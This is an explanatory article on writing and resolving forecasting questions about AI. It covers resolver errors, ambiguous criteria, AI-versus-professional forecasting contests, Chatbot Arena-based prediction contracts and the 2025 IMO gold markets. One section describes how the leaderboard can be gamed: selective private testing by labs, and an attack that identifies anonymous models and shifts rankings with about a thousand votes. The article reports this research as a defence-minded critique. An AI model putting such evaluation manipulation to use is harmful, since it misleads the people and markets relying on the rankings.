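# How to settle vague forecasting questions about AI: judges, staked disputes and arbitration

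## What resolving a forecasting question involves

A forecasting question asks about something that has not happened yet, and forecasters answer with probabilities. People put such questions to crowds, professional forecasters and increasingly AI systems, on subjects from elections to inflation. Many are now about AI itself, such as when a model will pass some exam, which company will lead, or whether a machine forecasts as well as a professional. Afterwards, a resolver, which can be a person, a body or a procedure, must compare what happened with the question's resolution criteria and declare an outcome, called the verdict. The resolution criteria are the written text that defines what counts as yes and what counts as no. The verdict determines forecasters' scores or payouts even when it is wrong, meaning that it differs from what happened.

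### One question from wording to payout

Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores public forecasts, runs contests in which AI bots forecast the same events as a team of professionals. In July 2024 it opened a question, *Will the winning bot in any Quarterly AI Benchmarking tournament ...* (2024), on whether the best bot would beat the professionals' combined forecast in at least one quarter before July 2025.

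The wording names the contest, the opponents and the deadline, and the contest itself produces a score. Another Metaculus question on the same subject was less specific. *When will an AI program be better than humans* at making Metaculus forecasts drew 185 forecasters, whose combined estimate stood at August 2032, and the platform annulled it, meaning it closed the question with no answer and no scores. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract and asks authors to leave little room for discretion, define terms and name a fallback in case a source stops publishing. If two careful people reasonably read the text differently, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will blend answers to two different questions.

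Thirty-eight people then entered probabilities on the 2024 question. Metaculus combines forecasts by taking a median that gives recent ones more weight, which was 19% on one copy of the page. Once a question is open, the platform strongly discourages changes to its text, since the new text might not match what earlier forecasters thought they were predicting. Forecasting was due to close on 30 June 2025, with the verdict scheduled for ten days later.

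Only Metaculus administrators, not the question's author, can give that verdict. They reject most proposed questions that would take more than about 15 minutes to resolve. A typical question fits within that limit, but a hard one may not. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a median of roughly 6 to 12 minutes for a person resolving questions with AI help, and up to 55 minutes for the hardest. For this question, the administrators could consult a table of contest results. Metaculus reported that in one quarter 54 bot-makers competed on 348 questions, and ten professionals answered 96 of them. The professionals stayed ahead of the bots in every quarter the question covered, so the correct resolution under its wording was No, and a forecaster who had said 5% deserved a better score than one who had said 40%.

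*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a common prediction market design in which traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise, so people read a price of 19 cents as a 19% chance. Polymarket, a large blockchain-based market, offers such contracts on *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* The winner is the company that owns the top model at noon Eastern time on 31 December on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by public votes on pairs of answers. If two models tie on rank and then on score, alphabetical order of company names decides. The rules also require a leaderboard setting called style control to be off. Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* uses the same leaderboard with the setting on, so two markets with almost the same title could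 in principle resolve to different companies.

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) distinguishes three steps in a prediction market: resolution, which selects the accepted outcome; settlement, which makes the payout enforceable against the locked funds; and redemption, when a holder collects the money. Resolution determines whether the question is answered correctly, because the later steps carry out whatever outcome it selected. When Metaculus resolves a question wrongly, a forecaster loses points and perhaps part of a tournament prize. When a market does, traders who were right lose money to traders who were wrong.

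### Four faults, and a test for them

Trouble at the verdict usually goes back to the text, and it helps to keep four faults apart because they call for different repairs.

A vague term, such as "parity", has borderline cases that no further facts would settle. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best AI entries on the institute's own benchmark roughly level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the company that sells those forecasters' services, disputed this. The dispute is partly about method, because the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them. New data could settle that part, but not how small a gap counts as parity.

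An ambiguous phrase has two or more readings, each clear enough on its own. Before OpenAI released anything called "GPT-5", a trader could take the name to mean either a product with that label or whatever model turned out to be the next big step after GPT-4. The rules of Polymarket's *Will GPT-5 be released by August 5?* accept either and exclude anything labelled GPT-4.5. One sentence like that resolves most ambiguities, though this one also introduces a vague term, since the model must be "recognized as a successor".

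Some cases simply never occur to the author. Suppose a question asks only whether an AI forecasts better than a human crowd, and the winning program reads the crowd's forecast, nudges it and finishes a hair ahead. The words are clear and sensible people will still split over whether that counts. (Metaculus did think of this one, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.)

A source can also disappear. The website Papers With Code kept tables of record results on AI benchmarks, which made it an obvious source for forecasting questions. Its address now leads to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face has its own leaderboards, but they cover a narrower range, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. A question tied to the original tables has therefore lost its source. Polymarket's best-model contract has a rule for a similar problem.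 If its leaderboard is unavailable, the contract stays open until the leaderboard comes back. If it never does, the resolver has to choose "another resolution source", because the rules don't name one.

Question writers usually check a draft with the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what it means. Decision analysts add that this clairvoyant knows every event and every measurement but has no judgment. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that has trouble passing. The clairvoyant would know every output of every system ever built but would still have to ask how to tell a supplied goal from an unsupplied one. Metaculus advises replacing such a question with several narrower ones that pass.

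The clairvoyance test works well on vague terms and ambiguous phrases, which an author can spot by rereading. It works less well on unforeseen cases. A real clairvoyant would foresee an odd case and ask about it, but the author can only imagine what might happen, and already failed to imagine that case when writing the question.

### Forecasting the verdict

Since scores and payouts follow the verdict, a sensible forecaster predicts the verdict. Let p be the chance that the event happens, m the chance that the resolver rules no on an event that did happen, and f the chance that the resolver rules yes on one that did not. There are two routes to a yes, and the right forecast is their sum:

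p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose an event has probability p = 0.05 and the resolver errs one time in ten in either direction, so m = f = 0.1. The probability that the event happens and the question resolves yes is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The probability that the event doesn't happen and the question still resolves yes is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The right forecast is the sum of the two, 0.14.

Scoring encourages forecasters to enter the probability that the question will resolve yes, even if they think the event itself has a different probability. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the forecast and the resolution (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event has a 5% chance of happening but the question has a 14% chance of resolving yes. Their expected score is 0.1204 if they enter 0.14 and 0.1285 if they enter 0.05. On a prediction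 market, a contract that pays $1 if the question resolves yes would likewise be worth 14 cents to them.

Anyone who reads 14% as the chance of the event overestimates it by a factor of nearly three. For near-certain events the forecast is too low (p = 0.95 gives 0.86), and at even odds there is no error. With these error rates, no forecast should fall below 10% or rise above 90%. This is a problem for questions about rare and drastic developments, where the difference between 1% and 10% is most of what a reader wants to know. The verdict does not fully settle whether the event happened either, since in the example only about a third of yes verdicts (0.045 out of 0.14) would follow a real event. The forecast can also move when nothing in the world has changed. If people decide that the resolver is lenient and raise their estimate of f from 0.1 to 0.2, the right forecast rises from 14% to 23.5%.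 A reader who knew m and f could work back to p, but platforms do not publish them.

Vague terms make the problem worse, because the formula assumes there is a fact about whether the event happened. In a borderline case there is no such fact, so m and f are undefined and the forecaster is predicting only the resolver's choice.

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether US forces would enter Iran. After an operation connected with an F-15E fighter, the price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue did not count as entering, but the contract resolved Yes. The paper notes that standard methods would class the people who had bought No as unskilled, although they were responding to public information about an ambiguous criterion. In the terms above, they had set f too close to zero. Outsiders are in an even worse position,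 because a headline price doesn't show how the resolver reads the rules. Nechepurenko (2026) observes in *Price as Focal Point* that people routinely treat a market price as a deep, objective probability even when the signal behind it is fragile.

### Two things that make verdicts go wrong

Careful drafting lowers m and f, but two pressures can raise them again after the question is written, and any method of resolving questions has to withstand both.

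One consideration is whether an attacker could profit from a false verdict. This depends on how the cost of corruption, which is the least an attacker must spend to obtain a false verdict, compares with what that verdict would earn. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the profit comes from. Once the true outcome is plain, contracts on the losing side trade for next to nothing. An attacker can buy 500,000 of them at two cents each for $10,000, and they pay $500,000 if a false verdict follows. Where people who have put up money vote on the outcome, Liu and colleagues require that the stake needed to control the vote be at least as large as the potential gain, which they estimate from the value of the positions still open. A resolver that is safe enough for a $10,000 question may therefore be profitable to corrupt for a $10 million one. Their example of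 a failed settlement is a Polymarket contract from March 2025, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed Yes before any qualifying agreement existed, someone else challenged it, and the contract still resolved to Yes.

The same comparison applies when one person or a committee resolves the question. It is then between what it would take to bribe or pressure the resolver and what someone would gain by doing so, and that gain need not come from a contract.

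People's understanding of a question's words can also change between its writing and the verdict, which is called interpretive drift. A rough check is whether the resolver, given the same facts, would have ruled the same way on the day the question opened. Drift that happens only in people's heads leaves no record, but some drift shows up in dated additions to the question, known as clarifications. One example is *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* on Manifold, a market that uses play money. The question's creator first proposed that the AI should have to win across at least half of Metaculus's questions. Later, the creator proposed a test over all the yes-or-no questions, allowing four months of one engineer's time, and that wording went into the text. People were trading throughout. Clarifications are also common on Polymarket, where Nechepurenko counted 1,549 by question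 creators. Matching them to the technical requests that ask for a verdict gave 1,711 pairs, and in 83% of these the clarification came after the request was made but before anyone had proposed an answer.

People disagree about how much ambiguous resolutions matter. Disputes are rare, affecting under 1% of the Polymarket contracts in the relevant group according to *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), and some think traders can price in an occasional strange ruling like any other risk. Odd rulings will help someone with thousands of positions about as often as they hurt. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* uses a contract on whether Nicolás Maduro "wins" Venezuela's 2024 election to argue that problems concentrate on contested events, where people most need a trustworthy answer. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, points out that every contract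 produces a loser, and that an undefined term gives the loser both a motive and an opening to complain to regulators or sue.

The dispute rate is a poor measure of how often questions are resolved badly, because it includes trivial cases and misses bad verdicts that nobody challenged. More than half of the challenges that Liu and colleagues examined arose because somebody proposed an answer too early. Spreading risk over thousands of contracts also doesn't help a reader who is relying on one question to learn one thing about AI. AI questions are probably more ambiguous than average. One participant in the argument guessed that a third of those on Metaculus, and two thirds of those on Manifold, were ambiguous enough to shift a forecast by more than ten percentage points, often because a benchmark question did not say whether the model could search the web or take a majority vote over many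 attempts. Nobody has checked these guesses, but a shift of that size is close to the nine-point gap between 5% and 14%.

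## What "as good as" leaves open

Suppose traders have bet $10 million on the question "Will AI be as good as professional forecasters by the end of 2026?", and the resolution criteria only repeat the title. A few weeks before the deadline, both sides have some evidence for their answer.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won the Cup before (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). By November, Alexander had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. But in December, Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that professionals had again beaten bots in the latest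 round of Metaculus's contest between the two. The team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

People can accept these scores and still disagree about the verdict, because the phrase "as good as" leaves open at least six choices, none of which the example question specifies.

### Six hidden choices

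"As good as" leaves open which people the AI has to match. In the autumn 2025 Cup, a bot running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 23rd against 539 people, which put it in the top 5%. Only 42 of those people had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and against them 23rd place was slightly below the middle. Metaculus's professionals are a more select group still, since the platform picks them for their track record and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

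The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of opponents. ForecastBench, the benchmark behind the parity claim of July 2026, mixes questions that software generates from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, in preliminary results, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on the data-series questions, but only two did on the platform questions. Good Judgment objects that even some platform questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little more than a sports database. It says its own clients ask about new situations with sparse data.

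How much each kind of task counts can change the winner. In Metaculus's spring 2026 season the bots trailed by 2.5 points per question on yes-or-no questions and led by 3.5 on numeric ones. There were 63 of the former and 27 of the latter, plus nine multiple-choice questions, and the bots narrowly lost. At the same rates, a season split evenly between yes-or-no and numeric questions would have put them about half a point ahead. (The samples are small, so this says more about weighting than about what bots are good at.)

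"AI" could also mean the best system, a typical one or a team. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, while a team of the top ten trailed by 0.26. When individuals competed separately, professionals took the first four places and six of the first ten. The best bot therefore beat six of the ten professionals, but the top finisher among 274 bots was probably helped by luck. Metaculus reduces the effect of luck in its team comparison. In spring, it chose the ten bots by their scores on questions the professionals had not answered, so a lucky run on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team.

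"As good as" also leaves open how much time and money each side may use. The spring professionals had three days for each question, while bots had an hour and a half. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. AI wins easily if the question means "as good for the same money". The result could be different if each side takes all the time it wants, but a contest with a fixed window does not test that.

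A fifth choice is what help each side may have. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier found that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it could see. Good Judgment cites this finding when it asks whether the top systems forecast at all or just repackage the market. Human forecasters get help too, some of it from each other. The spring professionals could read and discuss one another's forecasts, whereas ForecastBench's superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024. Good Judgment points to trial evidence that teams do better than individuals. De Neufville notes that top human forecasters also use AI for research, so a resolver might have to decide whether the opponent is a professional with AI or without it.

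Finally, the question might require only that the system exist, or that someone demonstrate it in public, or that customers be able to buy it. These can happen months apart, as they did at the 2025 mathematics olympiad, where unreleased models reached gold-medal scores. In forecasting, the leading systems mostly come from specialised start-ups. Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them, and expects the general models to match top humans by the end of 2026, the example question's deadline.

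With only two options for each choice, the title already covers 64 different questions.

### Why a near-tie does not show equality

Even after someone makes all six choices, "as good as" needs a statistical meaning, because a contest gives only a sample of how two forecasters would perform over many more questions.

Metaculus scores the two teams head to head. On a question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

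100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the professionals say 80% and the bots say 76%, the bots score about −5. An average of −0.26 corresponds to saying 79.8% where the professionals say 80%, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

Scores vary a lot from question to question, so the average could easily have come out differently. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the teams were truly equal, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 94% of seasons. These data therefore show no sign of a difference. But the p-value also implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, and a 95% confidence interval that runs from the bots being about 6.5 points behind to 6 points ahead. The results are compatible with equal teams, a modest lead for the bots, or a deficit larger than most people would call a tie.

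The parity claim about ForecastBench has the same weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether each leading AI system was as accurate as the superforecasters and failed to reject the hypothesis that it was. The p-values were 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The institute described all four as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, but cautioned that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than superiority. A p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence of a gap and even weaker evidence of parity. Small or noisy studies usually fail to find a difference, so if a rule counts "no significant difference" as a yes, the side that wants a yes has a reason to prefer bad data.

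Drug researchers ran into this problem long ago. A new medicine that is cheaper or gentler than the old one doesn't have to work better, but someone has to show that it is not much worse. They use a non-inferiority test, which begins by fixing a margin, the largest shortfall that would still count as good enough. Call the margin δ, and let D be the AI's true average lead over the professionals, negative if it is behind. The test starts from the assumption that the AI is too far behind, D ≤ −δ, and the data have to overturn it. With about 100 questions and a 5% risk of wrongly passing an AI that is exactly δ behind, the AI passes if

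observed lead − 1.66 × standard error > −δ

Suppose the margin is 5 points, the AI finishes 2 points behind, and the gap in scores has a standard deviation of 30 points from one question to the next. With 100 questions, the standard error is 30 ÷ √100 = 3. An ordinary test finds no significant difference (p is about 0.5), which someone might report as parity. But the AI fails the non-inferiority test, because the lower confidence bound is −2 − 1.66 × 3, or about −7, which is below −5.

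If the AI instead finishes 2 points behind over 900 questions, the standard error falls to 1 and the lower limit rises to about −3.6, so the AI passes. The ordinary test now shows a significant difference in the professionals' favour (p is just under 0.05). Both results are correct, because the AI is slightly worse than the professionals but within the margin. Whether that makes it "as good as" them depends on whether the phrase allows for a small shortfall, which the author has to specify.

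Metaculus's two 2026 seasons show how much the margin matters. In spring the bots were 1.25 points behind over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. The lower limit for a non-inferiority test is about −4.3. In summer the gap was smaller, but the scores were noisier and the limit is about −5.5. With a 5-point margin, the bots pass in spring and fail in summer. They pass both times with a 6-point margin and fail both times with a 4-point margin.

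The margin has to be in the resolution criteria before forecasting starts, because someone who has already seen the two limits can pick a margin to get either verdict and defend it as reasonable. The right margin depends on what people want the forecasts for, so statistics can't determine it. A gap of 2 points might matter to a bank that trades on small differences in probability, but probably not to a charity choosing between two projects.

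A strict margin also needs a lot of data. If the bots were equal to the professionals and scores varied as they did in spring, the bots would need roughly 500 shared questions, or about five seasons' worth, to have an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin. An author who wants a verdict by the end of 2026 has to accept either a looser margin or a real chance that equally good bots will fail the test.

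### How the example question comes out

Here are seven readings of the example question, with the evidence as it stood in early December 2026.

| What "as good as" means | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wins an open contest against people | AI systems came first and second in the Metaculus Cup | Yes |
| The ten-bot team scores at least as well as the professionals' team | 0.26 points per question behind | No |
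| The two teams' scores do not differ significantly | p = 0.935 | Yes |
| The best bot beats the best professional | Four professionals finished above every bot | No |
| The best bot beats most of the professionals | It finished above six of the ten | Yes |
| The bots are shown to be no more than 3 points worse | The summer data allow a deficit of about 5.5 | Undecided |
| AI matches superforecasters who work in teams and update their forecasts | No broad, recent comparison | Undecided |

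Traders on both sides could defend these readings in good faith, but the first yes is weaker than it looks. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of the specialised AI forecasting systems came third. On 20 August, late in the season that AI went on to win, a bot was leading but people were second and third. de Neufville, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies and so has an incentive to promote the results, compares them to exhibition matches and doubts that they prove equality.

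The sixth row is "undecided" because the data don't establish whether the bots are within 3 points, and a yes-or-no contract can't express that result. If the criteria require a test to demonstrate that AI is within 3 points, the verdict is No. If they require only that AI is within 3 points, there is a correct answer but the data don't reveal it, so the resolver has to guess or annul the contract. More data could settle that row and the last one, but not the choice of which row to use. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

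### Replacing the phrase with a leaderboard

Most question writers avoid all this by choosing a proxy. Polymarket's contracts on the best AI model are a good example, because traders have put real money on them and the platform has kept adjusting the rules.

The contracts depend on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, whose operator, LMArena, turns visitors' votes between pairs of unnamed models into scores. A model that leads another by g points should win a share of their votes equal to

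1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−g/400))

A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time. A one-point lead means 50.1%, and it still pays the whole contract.

The tie-break matters when margins are this thin. Under the rules for 17 April 2026, copied in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*, the model with the highest figure in the score column won, and alphabetical order settled ties. In a tie, "claude-opus-4-6" would therefore beat "claude-opus-4-6-thinking" because its name is shorter. By June the platform had changed the rules, and the version on Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?* compares models by rank, then by score, including any unrounded decimals behind the table, and then alphabetically. If two models had true scores of 1503.6 and 1504.4, both would be displayed as 1504. The April rules, applied to the displayed figures, could pay out on the weaker model if its name came earlier,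 while the June rules would pay out on the stronger one. The June contract also had a fixed list of models, so a model released after trading opened could win only as "Other".

With a rule this precise, the resolver can finish in a minute, anyone can check the result, and no one has to decide what "best" means. In the earlier formula for forecasting a verdict, m and f are close to zero, provided that "the event" means topping this table at this hour. Traders evidently value this precision. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* records that the contract on which company would have the top model at the end of December 2025 drew $2.4 million in trading and resolved to Google.

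The contract misses most of what people mean by the best model. Visitors mostly judge answers in a chat window, which is little evidence of whether a model can work unsupervised for a day on a large program. Length and formatting also sway their votes. The leaderboard's style control setting estimates that effect and removes it from the scores, but the April and June model contracts used scores with the setting turned off.

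### How laboratories can influence the score

A proxy also gives companies a reason to improve the score instead of the capability. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for its Llama 4 Maverick model, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released did much worse. LMArena said Meta's reading of its policy did not match what LMArena expected from developers, and it tightened the policy.

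Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one model. It found that some companies could test many private versions on the site and publish only the best result, and it counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top scorer will look about 10 points better than it is. New votes after release should gradually remove that advantage, but a contract with a fixed check time may pay out first.

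Data from the site is a more lasting advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. When they trained a model on arena data, its win rate on a benchmark resembling the arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model got better at pleasing arena voters, and more votes would confirm that, but they wouldn't show whether it got better at anything else.

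LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said that any developer could submit more models for testing, that one company's choice to do so did not make the process unfair to the others, and that it made no sense to list scores for models the public could not use. The last point is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the worry about selection, since the hidden scores let a company choose. LMArena also made style control the default setting, which reduces the reward for long and heavily formatted answers. Polymarket's 2026 model contracts use scores with style control turned off, which restores that reward.

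Outsiders can also manipulate the leaderboard. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that an attacker could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, even though the names were hidden. In an offline simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to move a model up or down the ranking. The team, which included people who ran the site, added defences that made the attack more expensive. A trader who can change the ranking doesn't need to bribe Polymarket's resolver, because the resolver would pay out simply by applying the contract's criteria correctly.

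An obvious proxy for the example question is whether the ten-bot team scored zero or better against the professionals in summer 2026. The team fell short by 0.26 points per question, so the answer is No. If the season had about 100 shared questions, as spring did, the total deficit was around 26 points. The team could have made that up on a single question by giving 91% instead of 70% to something that happened. Annulling one question on which it did badly could also have been enough, and in spring Metaculus dropped one of the 100 shared questions because it was too ambiguous to resolve clearly. Under this proxy, a trader with a large Yes position could try to get one ambiguous question on another subject annulled, without corrupting anyone deciding the $10 million contract.

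## When the wording and the purpose of a question disagree

Polymarket's leaderboard contracts are easy to resolve because the resolver never has to consider what traders wanted to learn from them. With other questions, an event can satisfy the wording but not the purpose, or the reverse, and the resolver has to decide which to follow.

### Two ways to read the criteria

A resolver can apply the resolution criteria as written, even if the result looks odd, or work out what the question's author wanted to learn and choose the verdict that answers that.

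All forecasters can read a question's text before they commit to a forecast, but only the author and perhaps a few friends know what the author had in mind. Resolving by the text also protects people on the unpopular side of a question, because a resolver who is allowed to look past the words can do so selectively, and nobody could prove it. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends tight criteria because they limit later disputes about what happened and who was right.

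Judging a question by its purpose keeps the forecast relevant to readers, who want to know what AI will be able to do. If the verdict depends on a form that nobody filed, a forecaster who understood AI perfectly but skipped the detailed criteria loses to one who read them. The published probability is then partly a forecast of whether the form will be filed, and readers who see only the title will take it for a forecast about AI alone.

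Lawyers describe the same choice as one between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow classes a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour as a rule and a ban on driving at an excessive speed as a standard. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to apply, so they save work overall when the same situation comes up often.

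*Systematizing Epistemics* applies this distinction to forecasting. It compares American accounting, which relies on detailed rules, with international accounting, which relies more on principles, and argues that forecasting platforms specify the details in advance by default without seriously considering the alternative. One reader replied that uncertainty about how a question will resolve probably does more harm than "more correct" verdicts would do good.

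Kaplow's argument seems to support rules over standards when a question has many forecasters. The resolver decides each question only once, which on its own would favour a standard, but Kaplow also counts the effort of everyone who has to work out what the law requires before acting. Forecasters likewise have to interpret the criteria before entering a probability, so a contract with 900 traders requires 900 interpretations before the resolver makes one. Two friends making a bet have less need for a rule, because they can just ask each other.

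Even a carefully written rule can leave some cases unsettled. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this the "open texture" of rules, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who had distinguished it from ordinary vagueness. Unlike a vague term, which already has borderline cases, a term with open texture may have none now and acquire one later. Chemists can define gold precisely, for example, but they would not know whether to call a metal gold if it passed every test for gold and also gave off an unknown kind of radiation.

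Hart gave two reasons why careful drafting can't prevent this. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. People who banned vehicles to keep a park quiet never weighed that quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so someone has to make that choice when the case arises.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, had replied to Hart's essay in 1958 that purpose matters even when the words are clear. Suppose some residents want to mount an army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe anyone voted for the ban with this in mind. Fuller's example is a good argument against relying on the text alone. Relying on purpose alone is also risky because, as Hart pointed out in his second reason, the author may never have had a purpose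 that covers the case.

### AI at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants try to solve six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. According to Scientific American, only 26 of the 630 students scored higher. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

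The two companies had their answers graded differently. OpenAI did not work with the olympiad's organisers. According to its statement, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, its experimental model worked without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, using the same criteria as for students. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quote the IMO's president confirming "a gold medal score". They add that the IMO checked the answers but not the system or process that produced them.

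In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how AI progress would unfold, compared forecasts of an AI getting gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano settled on 8%. A Manifold market based on their disagreement, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, attracted about 2,900 traders. It would resolve yes "if either Eliezer or Paul acknowledge that an AI has succeeded". The price was 45% shortly before the exam and jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Christiano then confirmed that an AI had succeeded, and the market resolved yes.

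Polymarket's contract would pay Yes "if any AI gets a gold medal in the International Math Olympiad" by the end of 2025. But the rules also named two outside prizes as the resolution source, with a Yes "if either source demonstrates that an AI has won the challenge/prize". The contract had about $1 million in trading from 929 traders, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data. In the last trades, Yes sold for 0.1 cents and No for 99.9, so traders regarded No as almost certain.

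OpenAI and Google could not have won the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, because they had used unreleased systems. The Grand Challenge's organisers wanted developers to release their AI as open source before the first day of the olympiad. The AIMO Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets funds, also requires entrants to share their models publicly. People involved in the Grand Challenge knew about the result. Jiang (2025), in *openai claiming gold medal results*, posted a link in the challenge's discussion channel on the day of the announcement, but that did not amount to awarding a prize.

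Yudkowsky had noticed this problem in 2021. When he read the open-source condition, he called it "the sort of foolish little real-world obstacle" that can make people judge a claim false even though the capability exists, and said that his own 16% probability was for the capability. The Polymarket contract acquired that obstacle just by naming its sources. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, a smaller contract on an American exchange, also relied on the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets.

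"No" was nevertheless the better reading of Polymarket's text. A trader holding "Yes" could point out that the rules made an award by one of the two prizes sufficient and never said it was necessary, but then naming the sources would have had almost no effect. The opening sentence also gives little support for "Yes". Only school students can enter the olympiad, so strictly speaking no AI can get a medal in it, which is presumably why Google wrote of "gold-medal level performance".

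A careful trader who gave an AI a 45% chance of reaching the gold threshold, and a one in ten chance that either prize would recognise it if it did, should have paid 4.5 cents for Yes. Anyone who saw that price next to the question's title would have concluded that AI was far from olympiad gold, but it reached gold a few weeks later.

The open-source condition did serve a purpose. If a company keeps its system private, outsiders can't tell whether engineers adjusted it after seeing the problems, or ran many versions and reported the best. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a market on the same contest, relied on trust in the developers. Its creator could think of no check that would prevent such cheating and still accept a result like the one Google announced in 2024, when its systems reached silver level but took days. A strict condition reduces the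 risk of a false yes but raises the risk of a false no. Polymarket's contract carried an extreme risk of a false no, probably without anyone intending it.

Polymarket then used the same wording and two sources for 2026. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* recorded trades at 82 cents for Yes before the olympiad, though only 99 people had traded. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that the Chinese company's model got the first perfect score by an AI in July. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports that Huawei's system also got full marks. AI can clearly perform at this level, but the contract still depends on two prizes that were set up to answer a different question.

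### A question can have several purposes

The Manifold verdict followed the text of its question exactly, so Manifold and Polymarket did not differ by one following the purpose and the other the text. Manifold's criterion was an acknowledgement by one of two named people. Anyone could check whether either had given it, and the difficult judgment about what counted as success was left to them.

Traders had already disagreed about that judgment early in 2025, when some argued about whether a new OpenAI model would count if it solved the 2024 olympiad problems. One thought this would settle the bet "at least in spirit". Another, who had just bet 10,000 units of Manifold's play money on No, quoted "built before the IMO" from the description. Christiano replied on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad.

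Before the exam he also explained how he would decide. He would accept a company's own grading "as long as it looks defensible to me". The system had to finish within the time limit, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems or make a hundred attempts and report the best. He explained how to treat formal translations of the problems and unreported running times, and he wrote three times that he doubted a complication would come up. Applying the standard conscientiously had produced a page of rules that did not exist when some traders bought years earlier.

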